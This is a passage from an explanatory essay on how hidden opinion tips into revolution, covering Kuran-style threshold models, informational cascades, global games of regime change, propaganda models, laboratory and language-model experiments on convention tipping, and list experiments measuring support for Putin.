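In the 1989 model, people with higher private preferences always change sides earlier. Michaeli and Spiro argue in *The dynamics of revolutions* (2017) that this is often wrong. In Egypt in 2011, moderate liberals and moderate conservatives began the protests, while the Muslim Brotherhood and the Salafis, who were the most hostile to President Hosni Mubarak's government, joined last. Moderates or insiders also began many of the revolutions against communist governments in Eastern Europe. Michaeli and Spiro attribute the error to the model's assumption that people can only choose between complete obedience and full protest.

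In their model, people also choose how far to dissent. Someone whose private view is t takes a public position s, while the government stands at R. That person chooses s to minimise

|s − t|^α + K|s − R|^β.

The first term is the discomfort of saying something other than what one thinks, and the second is the punishment for disagreeing with the government. K measures the government's strength and falls as dissent spreads. If α is below 1, even a small lie is painful and a bigger one is only slightly worse. If β is above 1, the government tolerates mild criticism but punishes radical criticism severely.

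Suppose α is ½, β is 2, K is 2 and the government stands at 0. For a moderate whose private view is 0.25, silence costs √0.25 = 0.5 and frankness costs 2 × 0.25² = 0.125, so she speaks her mind. For a radical whose view is 1, silence costs 1 and frankness costs 2. She does best to say almost nothing. As more moderates speak out, K falls. Once it has dropped to 0.5, frankness costs the radical only 0.5, and she joins in. (These numbers are an illustration.)

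Other parameter values produce different patterns of revolution. If the government punishes mild dissent almost as harshly as radical dissent, and people find small lies easy but large ones painful, radicals begin the revolution with radical demands. Michaeli and Spiro place the Iranian revolution of 1978–79 in this group. If people find large lies painful but the government punishes mild dissent lightly, the government's strongest opponents lead from the start and gradually become bolder. Their examples are the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 and the South Korean revolution of 1960.

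The model can also explain why a concession might backfire. If the government in the numerical example moves from 0 to 0.5, it comes closer to the radical's view. Her loss from frankness is now 2 × 0.5² = 0.5, while her loss from agreeing with the government is √0.5, or about 0.71, so she speaks out after having been almost silent. Michaeli and Spiro argue that two-option models cannot explain revolutions triggered by popular policies, and give Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union as an example. They overstate the difference, because Kuran's model allows a popular easing of repression to start a revolution. However, it holds the government's programme fixed, so it cannot handle a change in that programme. Kuran defends this assumption by arguing that a government losing support very quickly cannot change its position credibly. Nobody would have believed the Shah if he had suddenly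 announced that he wanted to rule by fundamentalist Islamic principles.

The objection about who moves first is also weaker against Kuran's 1991 article than against his 1989 model. The earlier model gives everyone the same rewards, punishments and need for integrity, so only private preferences can determine the order in which people join. In a footnote to the later article, Kuran allows that some people may have high thresholds because they are especially vulnerable to social pressure. If the Muslim Brotherhood expected harsher punishment than liberals did, a two-option model could also predict that it would join late. But Michaeli and Spiro derive the order from how the government punishes dissent, without having to assign each group a separate threshold. Testing their version would require measuring α and β before a revolution, since a researcher who chose them afterwards could fit any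 of these patterns.

### How much of the country people can see

Kuran's 1989 model also assumes that everyone has the same estimate of the opposition's support. Lustick and Miodownik (2019), in *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?*, tested what happens without this assumption. They built an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many individuals each follow simple rules, and varied how much each individual knew about the rest of the population, which they call the individual's zone of knowledge. They first had to refine Kuran's theory because it was not specified completely enough to run as a program.

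With those refinements, cascades were rare, but those that occurred swept through most of the population. Their likelihood depended heavily on how much people knew about what others were doing. The most important factor was how short-sighted the "early followers" (people who join soon after a movement begins) were. This mattered considerably more than the influence of the first people to act.

If people can see only what those near them are doing, this could plausibly help or hinder a cascade. Suppose five people in a town of 1,000 are protesting, and a woman would join if 10% of the town did. If she knows the true figure of 0.5%, she stays at home. If she sees only her eight nearest neighbours and one of them is protesting, the share looks like 12.5%, and she goes out. But if all five protesters live on the other side of town, she sees none, and might still see none after hundreds of people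 had joined. A simulation can show that such differences matter, but not what real people know about each other or how they judge what others will do.

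## How people judge whether others will act

Kuran's model takes each person's estimate of the opposition's support as given. In practice, people have to infer that support from what they see others do and what they hear about the government, and both can mislead them.

### Copying earlier choices

An *informational cascade* is a run of decisions in which people copy earlier choices and ignore their own information. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch named the idea in 1992. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a 2021 survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, explains it with an example of three people, Ann, Bob and Carol, who choose in turn.

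Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol decide in turn whether to join a new opposition party, which is equally likely to be honest or corrupt. Each has a private hint that is right 70% of the time, and each can see what earlier people chose but not their hints. Ann's hint is favourable, so she joins. Bob can infer from her choice that her hint was favourable. If his is also favourable, he joins. If it is unfavourable, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he joins. Before considering her own hint, Carol thinks there is a 75% chance that the party is honest. An unfavourable hint would lower this only to 57%, so she joins whatever her hint is.

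The fourth person therefore learns nothing new from Carol's choice and reasons just as she did. After a thousand people have joined, the only evidence in the party's favour is still what Ann and Bob did, and the chance that the party is honest is still 75%. If all thousand had revealed their hints, they could have been almost certain of the answer. Cascades start quickly. Even when hints are barely better than chance, three quarters of sequences are in a cascade after two choices, and all but about one in 1,000 are after ten. If the first person is slightly better informed than the others, a cascade can start immediately. The judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, avoided this by voting from most junior to most senior.

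Such cascades are fragile. If a newspaper publishes one new piece of evidence against the party, no more reliable than a single private hint, everyone's estimate drops from 75% to 57%. The next person with an unfavourable hint lowers it further, to 36%, and stays out. The thousand existing members make no difference, because 998 of them would have joined whatever their private hints were. The possibility that circumstances have changed can also be enough to break a cascade. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, there is a 5% chance that the right choice has switched after the hundredth person. The next person goes back to relying on private information, and the chance that the crowd eventually reverses its behaviour is over 9%.

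Public loyalty based only on copying would be equally easy to upset, but Bikhchandani and colleagues note that behaviour is much more stable in models like Kuran's, where people who deviate face penalties. A greengrocer who fears losing his job will not take down his poster just because he reads one newspaper report.

An informational cascade can form without anyone hiding an opinion. *Behind the Paradox of Logical People Ignoring Their Own Insights to Mimic Others* (Brown, 2026) describes doctors who refuse a kidney for the fifteenth patient in the queue because the doctors of the first fourteen refused it. Some of those fourteen patients may have been too ill for surgery, but the fifteenth patient's doctors sincerely doubt the kidney. Protests can combine both processes, since a large turnout makes joining safer and reveals how many others are unhappy. That information is central to Susanne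 Lohmann's account of the 1989 Leipzig demonstrations.

### Public events and private messages

Someone deciding whether to protest needs to know what other people want and what they expect. In a passage of *Rational Ritual* quoted in *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities*, Chwe argues that people are more likely to support an authority, or a movement against it, the more others support it. He also argues that rallies and ceremonies create the common knowledge this requires.

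Suppose that ten colleagues would each join a strike only if they were nearly certain that all ten would. An organiser texts each of them, and each text has a 90% chance of arriving. Someone who gets the text can be only 39% sure that the other nine got it too, so nobody strikes. If the organiser instead uses a loudspeaker that works 90% of the time, anyone who hears it knows that the others heard it as well. Both methods reach nine people on average, but only the loudspeaker can start the strike. (The numbers are an illustration.)

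Missed messages matter less in a large town where collective action needs only half the residents to succeed, because a campaign that reaches about 90% of them is enough. But if the messages arrive privately, as sealed letters do, residents can't tell how many others received them. A small protest in the main square can therefore do more to change what people expect of each other than a much larger number of private complaints.

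### A game of regime change

People can also judge the government's strength for themselves. A *global game* is a model of coordination in which each person has a slightly different, noisy signal of how strong the government is. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced global games in 1993, and Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin later developed them.

Let θ be the regime's strength, measured as the share of citizens who must attack to bring it down. A citizen who attacks loses c, which lies between 0 and 1, and gains 1 if the regime falls. A citizen who stays at home loses and gains nothing. If θ is below 0, the regime falls by itself, and if it is above 1, no crowd is large enough to bring it down. If everyone knew that θ was between 0 and 1, either everyone could attack or everyone could stay at home, in each case because they expected everyone else to do the same.

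Now suppose that each citizen sees only a signal, x, equal to θ plus a random error with a bell-shaped distribution and standard deviation σ. Citizens attack if their signal is below some cut-off x\*, and the regime falls if its strength is below some cut-off θ\*. Two conditions determine these cut-offs. A citizen whose signal is exactly x\* must be indifferent, so the chance she gives to the regime's fall must equal the cost of attacking:

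Φ((θ\* − x\*)/σ) = c.

A regime with strength θ\* only just falls, so the share of citizens attacking it must equal its strength:

Φ((x\* − θ\*)/σ) = θ\*.

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, for which Φ(−z) = 1 − Φ(z). The left-hand side of the second condition is therefore 1 − c, which gives

θ\* = 1 − c.

This result holds for any σ if citizens know nothing about θ beyond their own signals. If they start with some shared information, it holds in the limit as σ approaches zero. It holds because the citizen at the cut-off doesn't know whether most people's signals are higher or lower than hers, so she regards every turnout from 0% to 100% as equally likely. A regime of strength 0.4 would fall in 60% of those cases, so she attacks if c is below 0.6.

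Cutting c from 0.60 to 0.59 raises θ\* from 0.40 to 0.41, which doesn't change the outcome for most regimes. But a regime with a strength of 0.405 survives before the change and falls after it. If σ is 0.001, turnout jumps from almost nobody to almost everybody. If σ is 0.1, it rises only from 38% to 43%. A steady fall in the cost of protest can therefore bring down a government suddenly, but turnout jumps only if people largely agree about how strong the government is.

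Rumours have less influence in the global game than in Kuran's model. In Kuran's model, convincing people that the opposition is large can start a revolution if a tipping point exists. In the global game, each level of regime strength leads to only one outcome, and changing that outcome requires changing the regime's strength, what people stand to lose by attacking, or the signals they receive. This holds only if people rely mainly on private information. If everyone also sees a public signal that is precise enough compared with their private ones, a regime of the same strength could either survive or fall. A mass rally or a national broadcast could supply such a signal.

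### Estimates from coups

Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, fitted a version of this game to data on coups in about 130 countries between 1950 and 2021. They counted 839 cases of a country having at least one coup attempt in a given year, 376 of them successful. They had no turnout figures, so they used the database's descriptions of each attempt, assuming that attempts described as popular involved more than 90% of potential participants and conspiratorial ones less than 10%.

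Of the 82 popular attempts, 71 succeeded, while all 198 conspiratorial ones failed. This fits the idea that success depends on turnout, but the labels probably exaggerate the relationship. A plot that police uncover before it begins is likely to be labelled a conspiracy and cannot succeed, and a successful coup may look more popular afterwards than it was.

In their fuller models, Baker and colleagues estimate that the error in people's signals about regime strength is about 1.75 times as large as the variation in strength that country characteristics don't explain. If so, potential participants know very little about how strong their regime is, and the sudden jump in turnout that occurs with precise signals doesn't describe coups well. The estimate is rough, since stricter definitions of weak and strong attempts raise it.

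Baker and colleagues also simulated what would have happened with more reliable information. Among the 398 coups in this part of the analysis, successes rose only from 173 to 173.4, while large attempts that failed fell from three to about one. Better information therefore seems to keep people from joining hopeless attempts without bringing down more governments, although three cases are very little evidence. The simulation could not show whether information affects how many coups people attempt, because Baker and colleagues assumed that this depends only on the benefits of success. They also cite laboratory tests of global games that found only limited support for the predicted outcomes.

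### Propaganda and how far people discount it

Governments also try to influence the signals. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2011 working paper; journal version 2013) adds propaganda to the global game. The regime knows its own strength, θ, and can secretly spend resources to exaggerate it by an amount a, so citizens see θ + a plus an error. Citizens know that regimes do this and reason correctly about it.

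Propaganda can mislead citizens because regimes of different strengths exaggerate by different amounts. A citizen with a high signal can't tell whether the regime is strong or is weaker and spending heavily. If every regime exaggerated by the same amount, citizens would subtract that amount and the propaganda would achieve nothing. In the simplest version of the model, all regimes that use propaganda look equally strong on average. Regimes that are certain to fall don't waste money on it, so a high signal is also a sign that the regime expects to survive.

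One person who had very precise information and decided for everybody could often work out the regime's true strength. Separate citizens find this much harder, because their signals differ and each must also guess what the others have concluded. As their information becomes more precise, the cut-off falls towards 0, and every regime that could survive does. If c is 0.25, for example, regimes with a strength below 0.75 would fall without propaganda, but a regime with a strength of 0.1 could survive if it used propaganda and signals were very precise. Precise signals cluster tightly around their average, so a small exaggeration can stop nearly everyone from attacking. When signals are very imprecise, propaganda can backfire and raise the cut-off above 1 − c.

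More information can therefore help a government that can influence the source. Edmond gives the example of Nazi Germany, where the government subsidised cheap radios and 70% of households owned one by 1939. Radio also reached a mass audience at the same moment, which helps to create common knowledge. Media that are harder to manipulate hurt the government instead. In the simplest version of the model, raising the cost of manipulation by a given percentage changes the cut-off twice as much as raising the quantity of information by the same percentage.

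Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, let an opposition leader send messages too. The regime makes itself look stronger by y and the opposition makes it look weaker by z, so citizens see θ + y − z plus an error. Unlike the citizens in Edmond's model, these citizens take the signal at face value. A number of partisans attack regardless of their signal, and neither the regime nor the opposition knows how many there are when it chooses its message.

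When c is ½, a regime at the tipping point and its opponents send equally strong messages. These cancel out, so citizens' signals are accurate on average even though citizens don't discount the messages. This result contradicts the paper's abstract, according to which a regime about to fall sends no propaganda. When the opposition has more to gain from the regime's fall, both sides send stronger messages. Edmond also considered an opposition, but with citizens who do discount, and found that it generally made survival harder for the regime. In numerical examples with precise signals, the regime still did better than if neither side could manipulate information.

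Real people probably discount propaganda less than the citizens in Edmond's model and more than those in Lukyanov and Makhmudova's. Lukyanov and Makhmudova admit that their assumption may overstate the effect of propaganda. In the version of Edmond's model with an opposition, whichever side can produce propaganda more cheaply produces more of it whenever the regime survives.

### Acts that may have been paid for

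Seeing someone join a movement is less informative if that person might have joined for money. Lukyanov and Zolotarev (2026), in *Hidden Eligibility and the Credibility of Adoption*, analyse this problem for subsidised technology. An early user has a private hint about whether a product is good. She buys it only if the hint is favourable, unless she is eligible for a rebate, in which case she buys it regardless. A later user sees the purchase but doesn't know whether the early user was eligible.

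Let q be the accuracy of the hint and r the chance that the early user was eligible. If the product was equally likely to be good or bad at the outset, the later user's estimate that it is good, after seeing the purchase, is

μ = (q + r(1 − q))/(1 + r).

If q is 0.8, this estimate is 80% when no early users are eligible, 70% when a fifth are, and 60% when half are. When all are eligible, it is 50%, so the later user learns nothing from the purchase. A later user who needs to be at least 60% sure will copy the purchase if at most half of early users are eligible, but not if more are. Imitation therefore stops suddenly as eligibility rises, even though the estimate falls gradually.

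Revealing some of the subsidised users can bring imitation back. In the same example, suppose 70% of early users are eligible for the subsidy and the government publicly identifies four sevenths of them. The estimate after a purchase by anyone else then returns to 60%.

This applies to protest only by analogy, since the model has just two users and neither cares how many others buy the product. Paid demonstrators still make a crowd larger, and perhaps safer to join, but observers learn less from it about what the public wants. Observers can only guess how many people have been paid, so a false accusation of payment could do as much damage as real payments. Artificial crowds would create a similar problem.

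The threat of punishment has the same effect as payment. In Havel's street, nearly every shopkeeper had a reason to display the poster whatever his opinion, so r was close to 1. A careful observer would have learned almost nothing about the neighbours' opinions from the posters. Anyone who concluded that the neighbours were loyal was underestimating the pressure to display the poster.

### When a calm democracy becomes fragile

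People in a democracy may also hide their opposition if they expect to lose. *Political salience, endogenous bandwagoning, and regime resilience* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch, Huck and Humphreys, 2025) models a conflict in which citizens must either join an attack on the regime or defend it. They want to act on their political values but also to avoid punishment by the winners. *Bandwagoning* means acting against one's values to be on the winning side. *Political salience* is the weight people give to their values compared with the risk of punishment. Higher salience makes what Kuran calls integrity matter more.

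The effect of rising salience depends on how well the regime's safeguards deter attacks. *When Caring More About Politics Makes Democracy More Fragile* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a research centre's summary of the model, describes safeguards as weak if an attack smaller than the regime's hidden opposition would be enough to make defending the regime as risky as attacking it.

Suppose 30% of citizens privately oppose a democratic regime and 70% support it, all with equal conviction. Let s be salience and a be the share of citizens whom people expect to attack. With weak safeguards, let the extra risk of attacking rather than defending be 1 − 5a, so that attacking and defending are equally risky when people expect 20% to attack. Opponents will attack if s is greater than this extra risk. Supporters will join them if defending is riskier than attacking by more than s.

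When s is 0.1, opponents stay quiet unless they expect at least 18% of citizens to attack. When s is 0.3, they need to expect only 14%. In either case, once all the opponents have joined the attack, defending the regime is so risky that its supporters join too, even though they make up 70% of the country.

If the extra risk of attacking is instead 1 − 2a, the two choices are equally risky only when half the country attacks. Whether salience (s) is 0.1 or 0.3, opponents can't sustain an attack by themselves, so it grows only if supporters desert the regime. At s = 0.1, supporters desert when they expect 55% of citizens to attack. At s = 0.3, they desert only when they expect 65%, so higher salience makes this regime safer. If s rises above 1, opponents attack under either kind of safeguard even if they expect to be alone, while supporters stay loyal, so there is open conflict.

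With weak safeguards, the greatest danger therefore comes as salience rises from low to middling levels. Punishing failed attackers matters even in years when nobody attacks, because it keeps the tipping point out of reach. In the illustration, the tipping point falls from 18% to 14% as s rises from 0.1 to 0.3. Observers couldn't detect this by watching the streets or by secretly polling people on whether they prefer the regime, because in both cases nobody is attacking at first and 30% of citizens privately oppose the regime.

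## Laboratory experiments on tipping points

Nobody can observe a country's tipping point before a movement reaches it. In a laboratory, however, researchers can set each participant's private preferences and the penalty for going against the group, then check whether the group tips at the point a model predicts. Many of these experiments concern *conventions*, practices that people follow mainly because others do, such as driving on the right. The *critical mass* is the smallest committed minority that can overturn an established convention.

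### Paid to agree on a name

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, had people play a naming game online. In each round, two players saw the same picture of a face, and each typed a name for it without knowing the other's choice. Each player earned ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they differed, though nobody's total could fall below zero. The computer randomly assigned new partners after each round. Players saw only their own choices and their partners', and they were not paid for agreement across the whole group. Even so, nearly everyone in each group soon used the same name.

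At that point, confederates of the researchers all began typing a different name, such as "Mary", and kept to it until the end. Centola and colleagues recruited 194 people and ran ten groups of 20 to 30, arranged in five pairs. Confederates made up less than 25% of one group in each pair and between 25% and 31% of the other. The five smaller minorities all failed, as players who switched tended to switch back, and on average only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name in the final round. All five larger minorities succeeded: those between 25% and 27% brought 72% to 100% of the group to the new name, and the one at 31% brought everyone. In one pair, the successful minority had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

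The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, with nothing tested in between. In a group of 24, each confederate adds about four percentage points, so the experiment gives only a rough estimate of the critical mass.

Centola and colleagues had predicted a figure near 25% from a simple rule, in which each player uses the name that most of her last M partners used. With M at 12, the rule correctly predicted about 80% of players' choices. For a large group, it leads to an equilibrium condition like the one in Granovetter's model. Let C be the committed minority's share of the group, and let q be the share of all choices that use the new name. Let G(q) be the chance that most of a player's last 12 partners used the new name, counting a tie as half. Then

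q = C + (1 − C)G(q).

If C is 20%, the new name settles at about 21% of choices, because few players meet enough confederates in a row. As C rises, these runs become more common, and each player who switches makes further runs more likely. When C reaches 24.2%, the stable equilibrium and the tipping point merge at a q of about 32%. With a larger minority, the new name takes over completely. The researchers' simulations of 1,000 or more players also give 24.2%.

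A shorter memory makes a group easier to tip. If players remember only four partners, three confederates among them are enough to make a player switch, and the critical mass falls to just over 10%. If they remember 100, it rises to 40%. Group size had little effect on the critical mass in simulations of 20 to 100,000 players, though chance made the threshold less sharp in the smaller groups.

The critical mass threshold is sharp only in the long run. In simulations of 1,000 players, minorities of 25% to 30% did not reliably convert everyone within 45 rounds, the average length of an experimental trial, but nearly all had done so by 100 rounds. Researchers who stopped observing too early would overestimate the critical mass.

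### When the old norm becomes harmful

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied groups in which private preferences changed and participants had to start any change in behaviour themselves. In the naming game, by contrast, participants had no preference between names, and the researchers supplied the instigators. The 2020 study divided 1,020 students into 54 "societies", most of them with 20 members. In each period, the computer matched people at random, and each person chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, but one by one they began to earn more from green, until everyone did. If matched people chose different colours, both paid a penalty, and each person's penalty was larger when more of the society was choosing the other colour.

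Let b be the extra reward for choosing the colour one prefers and p the largest possible penalty. Suppose a share q of the society chooses green and the penalty is proportional to the share choosing the other colour. Someone who chooses green meets a blue partner with probability 1 − q and then loses p(1 − q), so the expected loss is p(1 − q)². Choosing blue costs pq² on average. The difference is p(1 − 2q), and a person who prefers green does better to choose it once b is larger than this. The tipping point is therefore

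q\* = 0.5 − 0.5(b/p).

Some people will move earlier because they think their example will speed up the change. Someone who expects to bring it forward by γ periods has a threshold of 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)(b/p), and is willing to go first if that threshold is below zero. Andreoni and colleagues estimated that γ averaged 1.73, with a standard deviation of 1.91. On those figures, about 1% of people would go first if the tipping point were 43%, and slightly more than half if it were 30%. The model therefore predicts change in nearly every society with a tipping point below 35% and in hardly any with a higher one.

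The results were close to this. All six societies with a tipping point of 30% changed to green, as did five of the six at 23%. None of the six at 43% did. In those six, the share choosing green never exceeded 20%, even when nearly everyone would have been better off with green, according to a summary the researchers wrote for VoxEU. Andreoni and colleagues call this a conformity trap. Pluralistic ignorance can't explain it, because the researchers told everyone in the instructions how quickly preferences would change.

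In six more societies, the participants set the penalties themselves. They set them high enough to put the tipping point at 40% on average, and five of the six societies stayed with blue. At first, people who still preferred blue chose high penalties. Later, people who preferred green did the same, to avoid the losses of a disorderly transition, and those who had just paid a large penalty were especially likely to raise it.

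Counting these six, the threshold model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of 24 societies. The researchers fitted the beliefs in the model to the experiment's own data, but the model also did well when they fitted it to half of the conditions and used it to predict the rest.

It predicted the effects of expectations less well. In the remaining 30 societies, Andreoni and colleagues kept the tipping point at 43% and changed a different factor.

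| Change to the experiment | Societies that switched to green |
|---|---|
| A poll of which colour people preferred | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences in other societies | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller societies | 3 of 6 |
| A reward for the four people who led | 3 of 6 |
| Immediate feedback on what others chose | 1 of 6 |

A forecast based only on rewards and penalties would have been wrong for 16 of these 30 societies. The researchers can explain the changes only in hindsight, by concluding that people had become more confident that they could bring change about. Participants could already work out each other's preferences, so the poll can't have taught them much about those. It probably worked by prompting everyone at once to expect others to change, as Chwe's theory of common knowledge would suggest.

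Immediate feedback reduced the number of attempts to start a change. Faster information may speed up a cascade that has already begun, but before then people mostly see that nobody else is moving. The reward for leaders produced more early movers in every society, but only half of the societies tipped, because the slightly more cautious people who had to follow were given no extra reason to act. Early movers tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity, and most would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue.

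### Gradual and abrupt change

Duffy and Lafky (2021), in *Social conformity under evolving private preferences*, tested how the pressure to conform affects the pace of change. They put 288 students into groups of 12. Everyone began with a private preference for X, and in half of the groups exactly one person came to prefer Y in each period after the first. A player's payment was the share of the group making the same choice, multiplied by $9 if that choice matched the player's private preference. If it did not match, the multiplier was $3 in the groups with weak pressure to conform and $6.43 in those with strong pressure. Under strong pressure, players therefore lost little money by hiding their preference compared with what they lost by standing alone.

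Suppose c people prefer Y and everyone chooses honestly. Each of those c people earns 9c/12, but could switch back to X and earn L(13 − c)/12, where L is the smaller multiplier. They earn more by choosing honestly once there are at least four of them under weak pressure, or six under strong pressure. By similar arithmetic, the people who still prefer X earn more by choosing Y once at least nine people prefer Y under weak pressure, or seven under strong pressure. Open disagreement can therefore last while four to eight people prefer Y under weak pressure, but only while exactly six do under strong pressure.

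In the second of two runs, in groups where one person's private preference changed from X to Y each period, public choices began to shift later under strong pressure but then shifted faster. Under weak pressure, Y took an average of six periods to reach a quarter of the group and four more to reach everyone. Under strong pressure, excluding one group that never changed, it took 8.4 periods to reach a quarter and only 1.2 more to reach everyone. Private preferences changed at the same steady pace in both conditions. Altogether, two of the 12 groups under strong pressure never changed, and continued to choose X almost unanimously after all their members had come to prefer Y.

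These laboratory results are direct evidence that slow persuasion can produce an abrupt public shift, and that stronger pressure to conform delays the shift but makes it faster. However, the participants were in small groups and saw how many people chose each option after every period, information that citizens of a repressive state rarely have.

### Populations of language models

Researchers have also run the naming game with large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) gave each player the rules and a record of its last few interactions, and awarded points for choosing the same name as its partner. Most populations were 24 copies of one model. The players settled on a shared name without anyone coordinating them.

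Populations of models also developed preferences that their members did not have individually. When copies of one model chose between the letters Q and M with no past interactions, they picked each about half the time. By the third interaction they chose M 56% of the time, because they reacted differently to the same mixture of successes and failures depending on the letter. The letter that a population tended to settle on was also harder to overturn.

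The critical mass was 2% in one case, or one player in a population of 48. In another it was 67%, a majority. In populations of a third model, players abandoned the weaker of two conventions even without any committed players.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that every model they questioned described the game as having only two players. The models also correctly identified the best strategy after a match, which is to repeat the same name, but if they had only followed that strategy, no committed minority could have changed an established convention. This is good reason to think the models had not memorised the tipping. It does not make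 them a substitute for human participants, and the original experiment did not use them as one.

In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured the critical mass needed to switch a population in each direction between every pair of eight conventions. They used four other models and calculations for very large populations. In populations of a DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3% could move everyone from one word to another, but the reverse change required more than 63%. For another pair, the figures were 21% and 29%. Every word earned the same points, so a convention's stability depended on which alternative it was paired with.

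A population that resists a direct switch to a new convention may accept an intermediate one first and then move on to the new one. But fewer than 10% of the routes with one intermediate step lowered the total commitment needed, and longer routes helped even less often. In politics, a compromise could play a similar role, although people might also stay with the compromise.

### Why 25% is not a general rule

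The result of the naming game has become a popular rule of thumb, although Centola and colleagues warned that they did not expect 25% to be universal. Estimates of the critical mass differ widely:

| Setting | Critical mass |
|---|---|
| Online groups studied by Centola and colleagues | between 21% and 25% |
| Their simulations, with memories of 4 to 100 interactions | just over 10% to 40% |
| Their simulations, with a new convention worth twice as much | under 10% |
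| Observational studies of gender in corporate leadership | 30% to 40% |
| Observational accounts of linguistic, political and social change | as low as 0.3% |
| Language models studied by Flint Ashery and colleagues | 2% to 67%, or none needed |

The observational figures are the least certain, since nobody varied the size of the minority while holding everything else constant. An activist group of 0.3% may have had many silent sympathisers, who would have made its task much easier. The naming game had no such sympathisers until the confederates began to play.

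Researchers also define success differently. In the simulations by Centola and colleagues, a minority is large enough if it converts everyone in 99% of runs. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), another study of language models, requires the minority to succeed in only half of runs. The time allowed can matter even more. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), Shymanski, Springer and Sen simulated committed members who could move around a network and meet new neighbours. In many of these simulations, the minority always won eventually, so its size affected how long the change took but not whether it happened.

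The 35% in the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues is the level of participation at which joining pays even for people who don't expect to influence anyone. None of those participants was committed to green in advance. Combining the two results into a rule that 25% to 35% of a population can change a norm confuses the size of a dedicated group with the difficulty of changing the norm.

### What the games leave out

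Shymanski and colleagues note that coordination alone can sustain a convention, whereas people back a norm with sanctions. Most political allegiances are more than conventions, and governments can add police and prisons to the social sanctions. In the naming game, players lost ten cents when they disagreed, and nobody could tell which partner had caused the disagreement. A government can identify its first few opponents, arrest them before they approach any critical mass, and raise the penalty as opposition grows. The closest parallel is the penalties in the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, but participants set these for one another, and they fell on people who chose either colour. How people respond to losing small sums is also weak evidence of how they behave when they fear for their jobs, families or lives.

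The confederates had another advantage over real activists, because they appeared at full strength. A political movement usually has to grow to that size while its members are exposed.

Participants also had no convictions about a name or a colour except those the researchers paid them to have. Real attachment to the old order would make people less willing to switch, though in further simulations Centola and colleagues found that a moderate bias towards the established convention raised the critical mass only slightly. Hidden attachment to the alternative would have the opposite effect. Using language models as participants does not solve this problem. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave 80% of its artificial participants a private belief opposed to a policy, and 55% to 65% conformed in discussion. Cascades occurred in only 3% to 7% of runs. But the instructions told the dissenters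 to share their thoughts "while fitting in", which partly caused their silence.

Finally, the change in a game is complete once enough players make the new choice, but a government can keep power after losing most of its public support if soldiers and police still obey it. If they don't, a much smaller group can bring it down. The rule that a movement succeeds once 3.5% of the population protests is about turnout against governments, so these experiments don't test it. Every player in the naming game also counted equally, unlike the citizens in Kuran's model.

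## Measuring hidden opinion and predicting collapse

Researchers knew what participants in the laboratory privately wanted because they had used payments to create those preferences. In a real country, they have to rely on what people tell them. Those people may have good reasons to lie, and a promise of anonymity helps only if they believe it.

A *list experiment* lets people answer without revealing their individual opinions. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many shopkeepers in a large city like Havel's dislike the poster. She divides them at random into two groups. The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and each shopkeeper reports how many are true of him, but not which ones. The average answer is 1.4. The second group sees the same statements plus "I dislike the poster", and the average is 2.0. Chance aside, only the added statement can explain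 the difference of 0.6, so about 60% of the shopkeepers dislike the poster. The researcher can't tell whether a particular shopkeeper who answers "two" is one of them.

People can easily hide their opinion of new neighbours from an interviewer. PONARS Eurasia's research memo *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* gives an American example in which people counted how many things on a list made them angry. Among respondents in the South, the average was 1.95 for the short list and 2.37 for a list that also included a black family moving in next door. The difference implies that 42% of them would be angry about the family moving in.

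The protection is incomplete, because a shopkeeper in the second group who answers "four" reveals that he dislikes the poster. The method is also imprecise, because differences in bicycle ownership add noise. With 1,600 respondents, the Russian studies described below had a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Asking fewer than 100 people directly would give the same precision, if they told the truth.

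### Support for Vladimir Putin

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's popularity real?*, used list experiments in early 2015 to test whether Russians were lying to pollsters about supporting Putin. In one experiment, respondents said how many of three politicians they supported, and the average was 1.11. When the list also included Putin, the average rose to 1.92, which implies that 81% supported him. When asked directly, 86% said they did. Four such experiments gave estimates between 79% and 81%, and the researchers concluded that his support was mostly sincere.

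Starting in late 2020, after the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues repeated the experiments and reported the results in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023). The gap between the two methods' estimates had grown to as much as 23 percentage points. Taken alone, this would suggest that many Russians had begun to hide their opposition.

However, people may also undercount when a list is longer, whatever the extra item is. Frye and colleagues call this *artificial deflation*. To check for it, they ran placebo experiments on politicians whom Russians could presumably judge without fear, including the Cuban leader Fidel Castro, the long-dead Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and Pavel Grudinin, a Communist presidential candidate.

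| Survey | Politician | Support when asked directly | Support in list experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Putin | 86% | 79% and 81% |
| 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% |
| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40% and 44% |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% |
| March 2021 | Navalny | 22% | 23% |
| June 2021 | Putin | 69% | 46% and 48% |
| June 2021 | Brezhnev | 61% | 39% |
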